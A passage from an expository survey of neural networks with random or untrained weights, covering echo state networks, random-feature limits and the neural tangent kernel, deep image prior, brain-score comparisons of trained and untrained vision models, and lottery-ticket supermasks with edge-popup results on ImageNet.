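A reservoir is useful only if its state depends on recent inputs and not on its starting state. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, built his method on this condition, the echo state property. It requires that two copies of the reservoir, started in different states and given the same inputs, converge to the same state. A reservoir without leakage has this property if W shortens every vector by at least some fixed factor. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1,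 so the gap between the two copies then shrinks at every step.

In practice people adjust the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W. In a single linear unit, x_t = ρx_{t−1} + u_t, an input's contribution is scaled by ρᵏ after k steps. With ρ = 0.9 about 12% is left after 20 steps, and with ρ = 0.4 only 1% is left after 5. Keeping ρ < 1 does not guarantee the echo state property, though many users assume it does, and *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* gives counterexamples. The condition only ensures that, without input, small disturbances around the zero state die out. The reservoir may still have another stable state, in which case its initial state permanently affects its later states.

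To fit the readout, run the training sequence through the reservoir, drop the first few steps, and stack the remaining states as the rows of a table X. If y lists the desired outputs, ridge regression gives the readout weights in one formula:

W_out = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

These weights minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their squares, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Jaeger's *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks* stresses that training the readout is a linear task with a unique solution, unlike training a whole recurrent network. In 2004, Jaeger and Haas reported predicting a chaotic time series 2,400 times more accurately than previous techniques.

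### Where reservoirs compete today

Better software and architectures have since made recurrent networks much easier to train, so reservoirs have lost their main advantage in many areas. They are still competitive in forecasting many short series. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) reports this result for 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from M4, a large forecasting competition. Each series covered at most 20 years, and the reservoir received only the previous value as input. The monthly series averaged about 128 observations, for which the paper's sizing rule gives a reservoir of 51 units.

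The table shows the mean forecast error. It is scaled so that 1 equals the average error, on past data, of a forecast that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

| Method | Monthly error | Quarterly error | Seconds per monthly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN (competition winner) | 0.870 | 1.097 | – |
| ARIMA | 0.897 | 1.139 | 0.41 |
| Echo state network | 0.898 | 1.111 | 0.36 |
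| TBATS | 0.899 | 1.160 | 1.00 |
| ETS | 0.905 | 1.121 | 0.28 |
| Theta | 0.911 | 1.171 | 0.04 |
| Simple recurrent network | 1.514 | 1.995 | – |

ARIMA, TBATS, ETS and Theta are standard statistical methods. On a combined score that also counts percentage errors, the echo state network ranks sixth on the monthly data and third on the quarterly data. The running times exclude the search for good settings, in which Häußer fitted 4.75 million networks to a separate set of series. The best spectral radius was 0.9 for monthly data and 0.4 for quarterly data.

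Häußer also repeated the fits on that separate set with 30 seeds. The monthly error ranged from 0.878 to 0.907 across seeds, a wider spread than the gap between the echo state network and any of the four statistical methods. The order of these methods in the monthly column therefore means little, and his tests found no significant differences among them. The worst seed ranked last mainly because of one series, where its error reached 60, while no other seed exceeded 8.5 on any series. He suggests averaging the forecasts of several reservoirs, which would reduce the effect of such failures.

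The simple recurrent network has trained inner weights but still does far worse than the random reservoir. However, it is a weak baseline, a standard benchmark from the competition that is trained on each short series separately. ES-RNN, which combines exponential smoothing with a network trained on many series at once, has the lowest error in both columns. So a random reservoir seems to be a good choice when there are only a hundred or so data points to learn from, but training the inner weights works better when thousands of series are available. Häußer did not test newer neural forecasting models, which may well outperform the reservoir by more than ES-RNN does.

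Some recent designs use reservoirs as components. *Echo State Transformer* (2025) combines reservoirs with attention and makes the leakage rate adaptive. Because a reservoir's inner workings need no training, it doesn't have to be a program, and engineers also build physical reservoirs, for example from lasers.

### What fixed features miss

Random features don't adapt to the task, so they can fit even a linear target poorly. Suppose the target is w*·x, where w* has length 1 and x has d independent standard normal entries, and the features are r random linear functions of x. The readout can only combine the r random directions, which on average capture a fraction r/d of the squared length of w*, so the best readout has an average squared error of 1 − r/d. With 1,000 inputs and 100 features, that error is 90% of the target's variance. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations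 of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that with r ≤ d/2 the error is almost certainly at least ¼.

For a linear target, increasing r to d solves the problem. Their main result is about a target that consists of a single ReLU unit, max(0, w*·x + b*), and here the cost is exponential. The length of w* is d³, and b* may be as large as 6d⁴ + 1. If a readout with weights u₁, …, u_r reaches a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then

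r × max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the readout weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features may be untrained networks of any depth, provided that their outputs are not exponentially large themselves.

The proof uses a wave-like function that rises and falls many times along one direction. Yehudai and Shamir build it from about 6d² ReLU units. In high dimensions, so many directions are nearly perpendicular that any function chosen in advance has almost no correlation with a wave along a randomly chosen direction. Random features therefore can't approximate the wave without a very large number of features or very large output weights. The same is true of at least one of the ReLU units, because if random features could approximate every unit with fewer features and smaller weights, adding up those approximations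 would give the wave.

By contrast, gradient descent can learn a single ReLU unit efficiently, at least when the unit has no bias, which is the case most proofs cover. It can turn the unit's weights towards w*, while training a readout on random features only changes how the features are combined, not their directions.

However, the theorem only covers very accurate fits. Dividing everything by d³ gives w* length 1 and makes the permitted squared error 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 100 inputs. A much rougher fit might be good enough in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out getting one with a moderate number of features. It also doesn't show that an accurate fit needs a huge number of features, because huge readout weights would satisfy the inequality too. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the number of features must be huge regardless of the size of the weights.

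### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

Fully trained networks can behave almost as if their features were fixed. Take a network with one hidden layer of r units,

f(x) = (1/√r) × [u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + u_rσ(w_r·x)],

where σ is the activation function and all weights start at a size of about 1. The factor 1/√r keeps the output at a reasonable size, much like the variance rules for random weights. If every wᵢ moves by a small amount δ in a helpful direction, each unit contributes about δ/√r to the output, and together they contribute √r × δ. To change the output by 1, each weight only has to move by about 1/√r. That is 1% for 10,000 units and 0.1% for a million. Researchers call this lazy training.

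Because the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to every weight, measured at the start. These slopes serve as random features, and the changes in the weights act as a readout. Their inner product, K(x, y) = g(x)·g(y), is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. If training uses half the squared error as its loss, one gradient step of size ε on an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the prediction for another input x by

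−ε K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The kernel describes how much training on one example changes the network's output for another. In the infinite-width limit, it no longer depends on the random seed and stays constant throughout training, so the network reduces to a kernel method.

This made it possible to prove that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks, but the proofs can require absurdly large widths. Yehudai and Shamir give one such proof for learning polynomials, and its formula requires roughly 10¹⁰⁰ hidden units for ten inputs and polynomials of degree 2. A more serious problem is that Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound also applies to the slopes of a random ReLU network, since these are features fixed in advance. Lazy training therefore can't explain how gradient descent learns a single ReLU unit.

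The alternative is feature learning, in which the inner weights change enough for the units to respond to different things. If only one direction out of 1,000 matters, training can turn many units towards it. A deeper network can also learn an intermediate quantity and then build on it. Sun and Gilbert proved that some nested functions of this kind are hard to approximate with random ReLU features, but that multi-layer networks with moderate weights can represent them efficiently. In their experiments on such a target, trained three-layer networks beat both random features and trained two-layer networks.

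Which of the two happens depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. With a factor of 1/r instead of 1/√r in front of the sum, moving every wᵢ by δ changes the output by only about δ. The weights must then move by an amount comparable to their starting size, however wide the network is, so the step size has to grow with r. The μP recipe, which shrinks a language model's logits as the model gets wider, follows the same principle and keeps wide networks learning features.

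## Untrained image networks and the visual cortex

A fully connected random layer treats an image as a plain list of numbers. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the layer's random features just as useful on average, because every pixel's weight comes from the same distribution. A convolutional network's wiring depends on which pixels are neighbours, so even its random features reflect the layout of the image.

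### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer uses small grids of weights called filters. At each position in the image, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. For a filter f with k × k weights and an image x, the output at position (i, j) is

y[i, j] = Σ f[a, b] × x[i + a, j + b],

where the sum runs over the k² positions (a, b) in the filter. The outputs form a new image, called a feature map, and a layer with 32 filters produces 32 of them. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights. A fully connected layer that turned a 32 × 32 grey image into one 28 × 28 map would need 802,816.

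This formula has two consequences that hold whatever the weights are. Each output depends only on a small patch of the image, so it reflects how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. Because the filter is the same everywhere, shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount.

Pooling then replaces each block of a feature map with one number, such as the largest value or the sum of the squares. For example, a one-dimensional image 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and an arbitrary filter with weights 0.7 and −1.2 give the feature map 0, −3.6, 2.1, 0, 0. Moving the 3 one place to the right changes the map to 0, 0, −3.6, 2.1, 0. In both maps, the largest value is 2.1 and the sum of the squares is 17.37. If the pooling covers only part of the map, the result can change when a pattern crosses the edge of a block, so real networks tolerate small shifts better than large ones.

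### Random filters with a trained classifier

In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from one layer of random filters with pooling. It correctly classified 53% of the images in Caltech101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. Training the filters as well raised accuracy only to 54.2%. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues tried to explain why random filters did so well.

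They worked out which input makes a single pooling unit respond most strongly, for a unit that squares the filter's responses and adds them up. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the image, it multiplies the strength X of each wave by a fixed factor F, and the unit's output is proportional to

Σ F² X².

When the squared strengths X² add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the factors F². It is largest when all the weight is on the frequency with the largest factor. For example, a random filter with factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 at three frequencies responds most to a pure wave at the second frequency, although it passes the other two almost as well. The formula doesn't depend on the wave's position, so the response stays the same when the wave shifts. Filters in real networks usually don't wrap around. Saxe and colleagues prove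 that a pure wave is still nearly the best input for such filters, and that its response gets closer to the maximum as the unit's field of view grows.

Even a random filter gives a unit that prefers one frequency and ignores position, and both properties are useful for recognising objects. To test whether this explains the accuracy, Saxe and colleagues put a different random filter at each location instead of sliding the same one over the image. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on grey images from NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and by 1.5 points on a grey version of CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 the best random network got 53.2%, compared with 28.2% for a classifier on raw pixels. Sharing the filter across positions seems to account for little of that 25-point gain. Most of it must come from small local filters followed by squaring and pooling, which both versions had.

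Training improved every architecture tested, and the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But many trained networks did worse than random ones with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. On the full NORB data, a network with random filters got 95.2% and a closely related trained network got 96.1%, although the random one had 48 maps and the trained one had 16. Trained networks have improved enormously since 2011, so these near-ties reflect the networks of that period.

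Random-weight scores also helped to choose between architectures, because across the 11 tested, those that scored well with random filters tended to score well after training. The top three by random score would have included the best trained architecture on both datasets. This is weak evidence by itself, since three random picks would have done so on both about 7% of the time, but the correlation across all 11 supports it. Using random filters instead of training them cut the time to score one architecture from 3.6 hours to 0.1 on NORB and from 28 hours to 1 on CIFAR-10. Saxe and colleagues recommended averaging over several random draws and left open whether the correlation holds in deeper networks.

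### Restoring an image with a random start

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used a convolutional network to produce an image instead of classifying one. Suppose x₀ is a noisy photograph. They fill 32 maps of the same height and width as the photograph with random noise and keep this input, z, fixed. They draw the network's two million weights θ at random, so its output f(z; θ) is at first a meaningless image. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower

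|f(z; θ) − x₀|²,

the squared difference between the output and the noisy photograph. After about 2,000 steps they stop, and the network's output at that point is the restored image.

The network that produces the restored image is trained, because gradient descent has adjusted all of its weights. The method is unusual in that its only training data is one damaged image, without even a clean copy of the photograph.

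Training has to stop early because a network with two million weights can reproduce a 512 × 512 colour image, which has about 786,000 values, exactly, noise included. The method works because gradient descent fits the picture before it fits the noise. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to a natural image, that image with added noise, that image with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two.

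The same procedure handles other kinds of damage with a different loss. To enlarge an image, the loss compares a shrunken copy of the output with the small original. To fill in missing pixels, the loss counts only the known ones. In a convolutional network, the same weights produce the known and missing pixels, so fitting the known ones also fills the gaps. Adjusting the pixels directly would leave the missing ones unchanged, since the loss doesn't depend on them.

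Restoration quality is usually measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error) for pixel values from 0 to 255. Higher is better, and halving the squared error adds 3 decibels (dB). Nine colour images with noise of standard deviation 25 started at about 20.2 dB, and the method raised this to 29.22 dB. Averaging the outputs of the last steps increased it to 30.43 dB, and also averaging two runs increased it to 31.00 dB. CBM3D, a strong method that doesn't learn from data, reached 31.42 dB.

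For fourfold enlargement, Ulyanov and colleagues' method reached a PSNR of 29.90 dB on the standard test set Set5, compared with 28.43 for bicubic enlargement and 32.10 for SRResNet, a network trained on a large dataset. By this measure it closes about 40% of the gap between the two, though they write that visually it seems to close most of the gap to trained networks. When half the pixels were missing, the method beat an earlier technique on all 11 test images, by about 2.3 dB on average. They did not expect it to fill in something like a missing face, because that would require knowing what faces look like.

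Ulyanov and colleagues conclude that a network's structure captures much of the low-level statistics of images before any learning. That is fair, but people chose the structure, and some structures work much better than others. In their tests on filling in missing parts of images, deeper networks did better, skip connections made the results much worse, and the learning rate also affected the results. So some knowledge about photographs enters through these choices.

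### Why the picture comes before the noise

Much of the effect comes from fixed smoothing steps inside the network. The generator starts from coarse maps and enlarges them by interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels similar. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, an overview by Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), describes a simplified design by Heckel and Hand called the deep decoder. Its enlargement steps are fixed, and its weights only mix maps at the same pixel, so it learns no spatial filters. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) shows that a large version of the deep decoder also fits natural images much faster than noise, so the effect does not require learning such filters.

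In very wide networks, where the neural tangent kernel governs training, each pattern in the error shrinks at its own rate. Suppose coarse patterns shrink by 10% per step and fine ones by 0.1%. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the coarse error is left, but 95% of the fine error. A photograph has most of its energy in coarse patterns, while noise is spread evenly across coarse and fine ones, so stopping at that point keeps most of the picture and leaves out most of the noise. *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026) describes early stopping as a form of low-pass filtering. Sharp detail is also fine-grained, so it arrives late and may be lost.

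A small deep decoder cannot fit the noise at all. For a version with one layer and k channels, which enlarges a map of n₀ pixels to n pixels, Heckel and Hand proved that the part of the noise left unfitted is almost certainly at least

1 − 20 k² log(n₀) / n

of the noise's total squared size. With 10 channels and an enlargement from 256 × 256 to 512 × 512, that is about 91%. No early stopping is necessary, but with so few weights the network also struggles to reproduce fine textures.

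For larger networks, the practical problem is when to stop training. Arridge and colleagues reconstructed a walnut from X-ray measurements taken at 60 angles. Its outline was visible after 100 steps, and the best image came fairly early. The loss kept falling long afterwards, so it can't be used alone to decide when to stop. One existing rule is based on how much the output fluctuates from step to step. In the walnut test, it gave a better image than running to the end, but not the best one.

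Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, start from an ideal case with two noisy copies of the same image. Fit the network to the first copy and compare its output with the second, y₂. Since the noise in y₂ has nothing to do with the output, the average squared difference is

|output − clean image|² + average squared size of the noise.

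The last term is constant, so the difference is smallest exactly when the output is closest to the clean image. A second copy is rarely available, so Huang and colleagues make substitutes from the one damaged image. In their tests on photographs and medical images, this method beat existing stopping rules without needing an accurate estimate of the noise level.

Other variants are less independent of data than the original method. Arridge and colleagues describe networks that take a rough reconstruction as input instead of noise. Another variant first trains the network on synthetic images, which shortens the fitting but means the starting weights are no longer random.

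### Textures from fixed random filters

Random filters can also be used to imitate textures, by keeping the weights fixed and changing the image. To imitate gravel, for example, a program passes a photograph of it through a convolutional network and records how strongly the feature maps in each layer correlate with one another. The program then adjusts the pixels of a noise image until its correlations match those of the photograph. Because the correlations don't depend on where anything is, the result is a new image of gravel with the stones in different places.

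Earlier work used networks trained on object recognition to generate textures, redraw photographs in the style of a painting, and reconstruct images from their features. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* reports that an untrained network produces textures almost indistinguishable from the original and from those of the trained network. The untrained network also gives good results in redrawing photographs. In reconstructing images, random weights gave better results than trained ones in the same architecture. A likely reason is that a network trained to name objects discards details that don't affect the name, while random filters have no such bias.

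### How a brain score is computed

Neuroscientists compare image networks with the visual cortex by showing the same pictures to both. In people they mostly use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex in area V1, where cells respond to local edges and contrast. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to areas such as the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where responses depend more on objects.

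For one common score, researchers use ridge regression to predict each voxel's response to a set of pictures from the features of one layer. This is the same penalised fit that echo state networks use for their readouts. The researchers then predict the responses to pictures left out of the fit, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Because the readout is fitted to brain data, the model being scored is only partly random, even when the network itself is untrained.

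Representational similarity analysis (RSA) usually needs no fitting. For every pair of pictures, researchers calculate how different the two response patterns are, often as 1 minus their correlation. They do this once for the network and once for the brain, and then correlate the two lists of differences. With 720 pictures, each list has 258,840 entries. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the network also tend to produce similar responses in the brain. The result depends on how the difference between responses is calculated.

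Neither score can reach 1, because the brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Researchers estimate the highest attainable score, called the noise ceiling, from repeated showings or from how closely different people's brain responses agree.

Random networks can score well above zero because photographs are so regular. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, 20 randomly initialised ResNet-18 networks shared some response dimensions despite having different seeds. These shared dimensions came from passing natural images through layers of random filters. For example, brightness and contrast vary a lot from photo to photo, and almost any set of local filters will register those differences.

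### The case for architecture

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, an image classifier, with human inferior temporal cortex. They concluded that the architecture contributes more than the learned weights to the similarity between the network and this brain region.

The most prominent recent result of this kind is *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared untrained fully connected networks, transformers and convolutional networks, and greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer. The fully connected networks and transformers became somewhat better at predicting brain activity through a linear fit,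 and the convolutional networks improved far more. In some tests on monkey inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the convolutional networks rivalled an AlexNet fully trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. On human brain scans, the best of them came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in higher areas.

When the team removed the ReLUs, scores dropped sharply and extra width no longer helped. Scores also fell when the team shuffled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a patch. Both changes left the number of weights about the same, so the drops are good evidence that locality and nonlinearity matter. But the comparison network, AlexNet, dates from 2012, and the 70% in higher areas leaves a substantial part for training to explain. The untrained network was also much worse than AlexNet at recognising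 scenes, so a high brain score doesn't imply that a network recognises scenes well.

### The case for training

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compares how well 32 image networks predict the firing of cells in four areas of visual cortex. Training the networks clearly reduced the prediction error in V2, V4 and IT, but made only a small difference in V1.

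They also worked out what training improves. A layer's features vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and a regression learns the strong directions from fewer examples. The prediction error is a sum over all directions,

error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the share of the brain's response that lies along direction i, and Eᵢ is the fraction of that share the regression still misses. Random features can be rich enough to contain the relevant information and still predict poorly, if most of the brain's response lies along weak directions. Canatar and colleagues attribute the advantage of trained networks to better alignment, meaning that more of the brain's response lies along directions that the regression can learn.

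*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used recordings from 1,090 electrodes inside the brains of seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, as they watched films. The researchers took features from trained and untrained versions of 14 networks for vision, language or both, and fitted ridge regressions to predict each electrode's signal. Trained networks predicted the signal better at all 278 electrodes where the team compared the two versions statistically. On average, training raised the correlation between predicted and recorded signals by 0.107, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.238. At another 120 electrodes, only a trained network predicted the signal reliably. The paper's figures do not account for a further 100 electrodes that had a usable signal.

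That is a large gain for data like these, since the average correlation over all electrodes and all networks, trained and untrained, was 0.142. The researchers tested on separate stretches of film, because neighbouring moments resemble each other and random splitting could have put near-copies of the test moments into the training data.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Both Kazemian and colleagues and Canatar and colleagues find that the difference between trained and untrained networks is smallest in the earliest visual areas and larger in later ones. The results also depend on how the networks are fitted to brain data. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures on 62 pictures of objects and found that all of them predict human IT well after both training and fitting to brain data. Kazemian and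 colleagues gave the regression a huge number of random features, which helps it find useful ones in an untrained network.

### When the ranking depends on the score

Some researchers have reported that untrained networks resemble V1 more closely than trained ones do. Nils Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained by several learning rules. His *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) then reported that a single pass through the training data lowered the similarity to V1 by 25% to 90%, but in August 2026 he added a correction saying that this second paper's central finding is not supported.

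A third paper, from November, gives the reason. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared the first layers of two versions of a small convolutional network, one untrained and one trained on CIFAR-10, with V1 in two sets of brain scans. In THINGS, three people looked at 720 pictures of objects. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), eight people looked at 515 scenes. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's, so a positive number means the untrained one did better.

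| Scoring method | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| RSA, voxel responses as recorded | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, voxels normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxel responses as recorded, network units standardised | +0.002 | −0.004 |

The trained network scores higher than the untrained one under regression in both datasets, and in NSD it did so for all eight people. When the same networks are compared using RSA on the recorded responses, the untrained network scores higher, again for all eight.

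The cause is a pattern of responses that all pictures share. Some voxels simply respond more than others, whatever the picture. Suppose that each picture produces this shared pattern with some strength g, plus an unrelated pattern of its own with strength 1. For pictures i and j, the correlation between the two responses is then

gᵢ gⱼ / √((1 + gᵢ²)(1 + gⱼ²)).

Two pictures with g = 3 differ by only 0.1 on the RSA measure, while two with g = 1 differ by 0.5, although the pictures in each pair have nothing else in common. The differences now mainly reflect how strongly each picture drives the area.

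This happened in the real data. In NSD, the brain's list of differences had a correlation of 0.88 with a list based on response strength alone, which dropped to 0.07 after normalising within sessions. Response strength also dominated the untrained network's list (0.56), much more than the trained network's (0.21). The brain's and the network's lists had the same kind of distortion, and the untrained network had more of it, but it did not match the strength of the brain's responses to individual pictures any better. When Leutenegger removed the response-strength component from both lists, the advantage fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

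Regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the shared pattern. Normalising over the whole experiment didn't remove this pattern in THINGS, because all 720 pictures came from one session, whose average differed from the average across all sessions.

There are good reasons to trust this result. Leutenegger predicted the advantage in the recorded NSD responses before downloading them, and he lists all the predictions that failed (24 of 88). Six standard architectures trained on ImageNet also outperformed their untrained versions in NSD under NSD's usual normalisation. In THINGS, though, a small advantage for the untrained network remains when RSA measures differences as plain distances (+0.023), and he has no explanation for it. Of the 28 distinct ways of running RSA on THINGS, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured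 the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive.

He also tried a much simpler model, which recorded only the brightness and local contrast of each picture on a coarse grid. With 32 numbers per picture, it predicted V1 in NSD with a correlation of 0.417. This was better than both the trained network (0.395) and the untrained one (0.342), which used 512 numbers each. The untrained network reached 87% of the trained network's score, but in V1, at least, similar scores from trained and untrained networks may mean only that both pick up the same simple properties of the picture.

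### Language areas

Untrained language models have also done well at predicting brain activity. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* notes that in earlier work, including a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, training did not always help with language as it did with vision. In the paper's own data, though, every trained language model predicted brain activity better than its untrained version.

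How researchers split the data into training and test sets may explain part of the disagreement. An untrained transformer's attention layers roughly average over the words so far, so its features change slowly through a passage and reflect which words have appeared. If neighbouring sentences are divided between the two sets, a regression can predict well by identifying the passage, even if the features contain no knowledge of language. Identifying the passage in this way is much harder when the test data come from a separate stretch of film.

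### What a brain score can show about training

A brain score depends on the network, the fitting method, the set of pictures and how the recordings were prepared. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to change only the network's weights. The gain of 0.107 comes from a comparison like this. Comparing a wide untrained network with AlexNet doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two also differ in architecture and number of features.

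*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that some networks with random weights match visual cortex better than trained classifiers do, whether the match is measured by regression or by representational similarity analysis. But an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for this match, so the architectures already contained information about the brain, and the result doesn't show how well an arbitrary untrained network would match visual cortex.

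Training many networks and varying one thing at a time is a better design. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) does this with a family of vision transformers that differ in architecture, training and image type.

Even a clear benefit from training is little evidence of how the brain acquired its features. Training a network on photographs might represent an infant's visual experience, or it might represent evolution, which could have built in the same features before birth. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* treats these as separate hypotheses. It tests the role of built-in structure by giving a linear classifier the features of untrained convolutional networks with 10 to 34 layers. If built-in spatial structure were enough, these networks should perform as well as trained ones, and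 larger networks should outperform smaller ones.

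## Useful subnetworks found inside random weights

Pruning a network means removing some of its connections. A mask assigns 1 to each weight that is kept and 0 to each that is removed. Multiplying each weight by its mask value gives the pruned network, or subnetwork. With a well-chosen mask, a network whose weights are still random can classify images about as well as a smaller trained network.

### Two lottery ticket hypotheses

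Engineers can often remove up to 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but training the pruned network from scratch had usually given worse results. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) avoided this problem by training a network, removing the smallest weights, resetting the others to their original random values and training again. They repeated the cycle to prune further. On a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they removed 20% of the remaining weights in each cycle, and accuracy fell below the full network's only when 2.9% of the weights were left. When they gave the remaining weights new random values instead, accuracy fell below the full network's at 21.1%.

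The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a random network contains a sparse subnetwork (one with few connections) that can match the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket". Its weights still need training, and finding it requires training the full network first.

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that already performs well without any weight training. The original hypothesis, which is about subnetworks that train well, is now often called the weak one. A subnetwork that trains well might be useless before training, and training might add little to one that is already accurate.

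### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across strong tickets while studying weak tickets in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). They applied a mask from Frankle and Carbin's procedure to the untrained MNIST network without retraining it. The masked network reached nearly 40% accuracy, compared with about 10% with no mask or a random mask.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that masking is itself a kind of training. Suppose one weight goes from 0.3 to 0.02 during training and another from 0.3 to 0.9. The mask sets the first to zero, close to its trained value, and leaves the second at 0.3. Overall, the masked network is closer to the trained one than the random network was. To test this idea, they froze the pruned weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, and the networks usually trained less well.

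"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" used the name "supermasks" for masks that beat chance without weight training, and tested ways to find better ones. Removing weights whose sign had changed in training helped a lot. So did replacing each remaining weight with a constant that kept its random sign but had the same size throughout the layer. Learning the mask directly worked best. This method gives each connection an adjustable number m, keeps the connection with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and adjusts m by SGD. Rescaling each layer's weights to make up for the missing connections improved the results further.

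| Treatment | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mask taken from trained weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Same, with signed constants | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Learned mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Learned mask, rescaled | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Learned mask, rescaled, signed constants | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary weight training | 97.7% | 78.3% |

The masked networks have a slight advantage in this comparison because each score is the best over several amounts of pruning, so their 0.3-point lead over ordinary training on MNIST means little. Still, learning which connections to keep clearly gave most of the improvement that learning the weights gave.

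### Edge-popup, step by step

Zhou and colleagues' method draws a new subnetwork at random on every pass, so in a large network it almost never draws the same one twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that this made the gradients unstable. Their algorithm, edge-popup, does not choose subnetworks by random sampling.

Every connection gets a score s, and the weights never change. On the forward pass, each layer uses only the connections with the highest scores, say the top 30%. On the way back, the computer works out how the loss L would change if the total input I of a unit rose slightly. It then updates the score of every connection into that unit,

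s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × w × Z,

where α is the step size, w the connection's fixed weight and Z the signal arriving through it. Strictly speaking, the gradient with respect to a score is zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which connections are on top. Edge-popup ignores the cut-off when it computes gradients, a trick called the straight-through estimator.

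In this example, a unit has three possible connections and keeps the best two. The loss falls as the unit's input rises, with ∂L/∂I = −1, and α is 0.1.

| Connection | w × Z | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

At first the unit uses A and B, and its input is −0.3. After the update it uses A and C, and its input is 1.1. C's score rose even while C was switched off, because its signal would have pushed the input in the right direction. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the network stays the same.

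The share of connections to keep is a setting, and values between 30% and 70% worked best on CIFAR-10. Keeping every connection leaves the original random network, with random outputs. The number of possible subnetworks is also largest when half the connections are kept. With ten connections, for example, there are 252 ways to keep five but only ten ways to keep nine.

### The ImageNet result

The best-known result comes from ImageNet. The subnetworks in the table keep 30% of their connections.

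| Network | Method | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Edge-popup, signed constants | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Edge-popup, bell curve | 20.6 million | 67.95% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Edge-popup, signed constants | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
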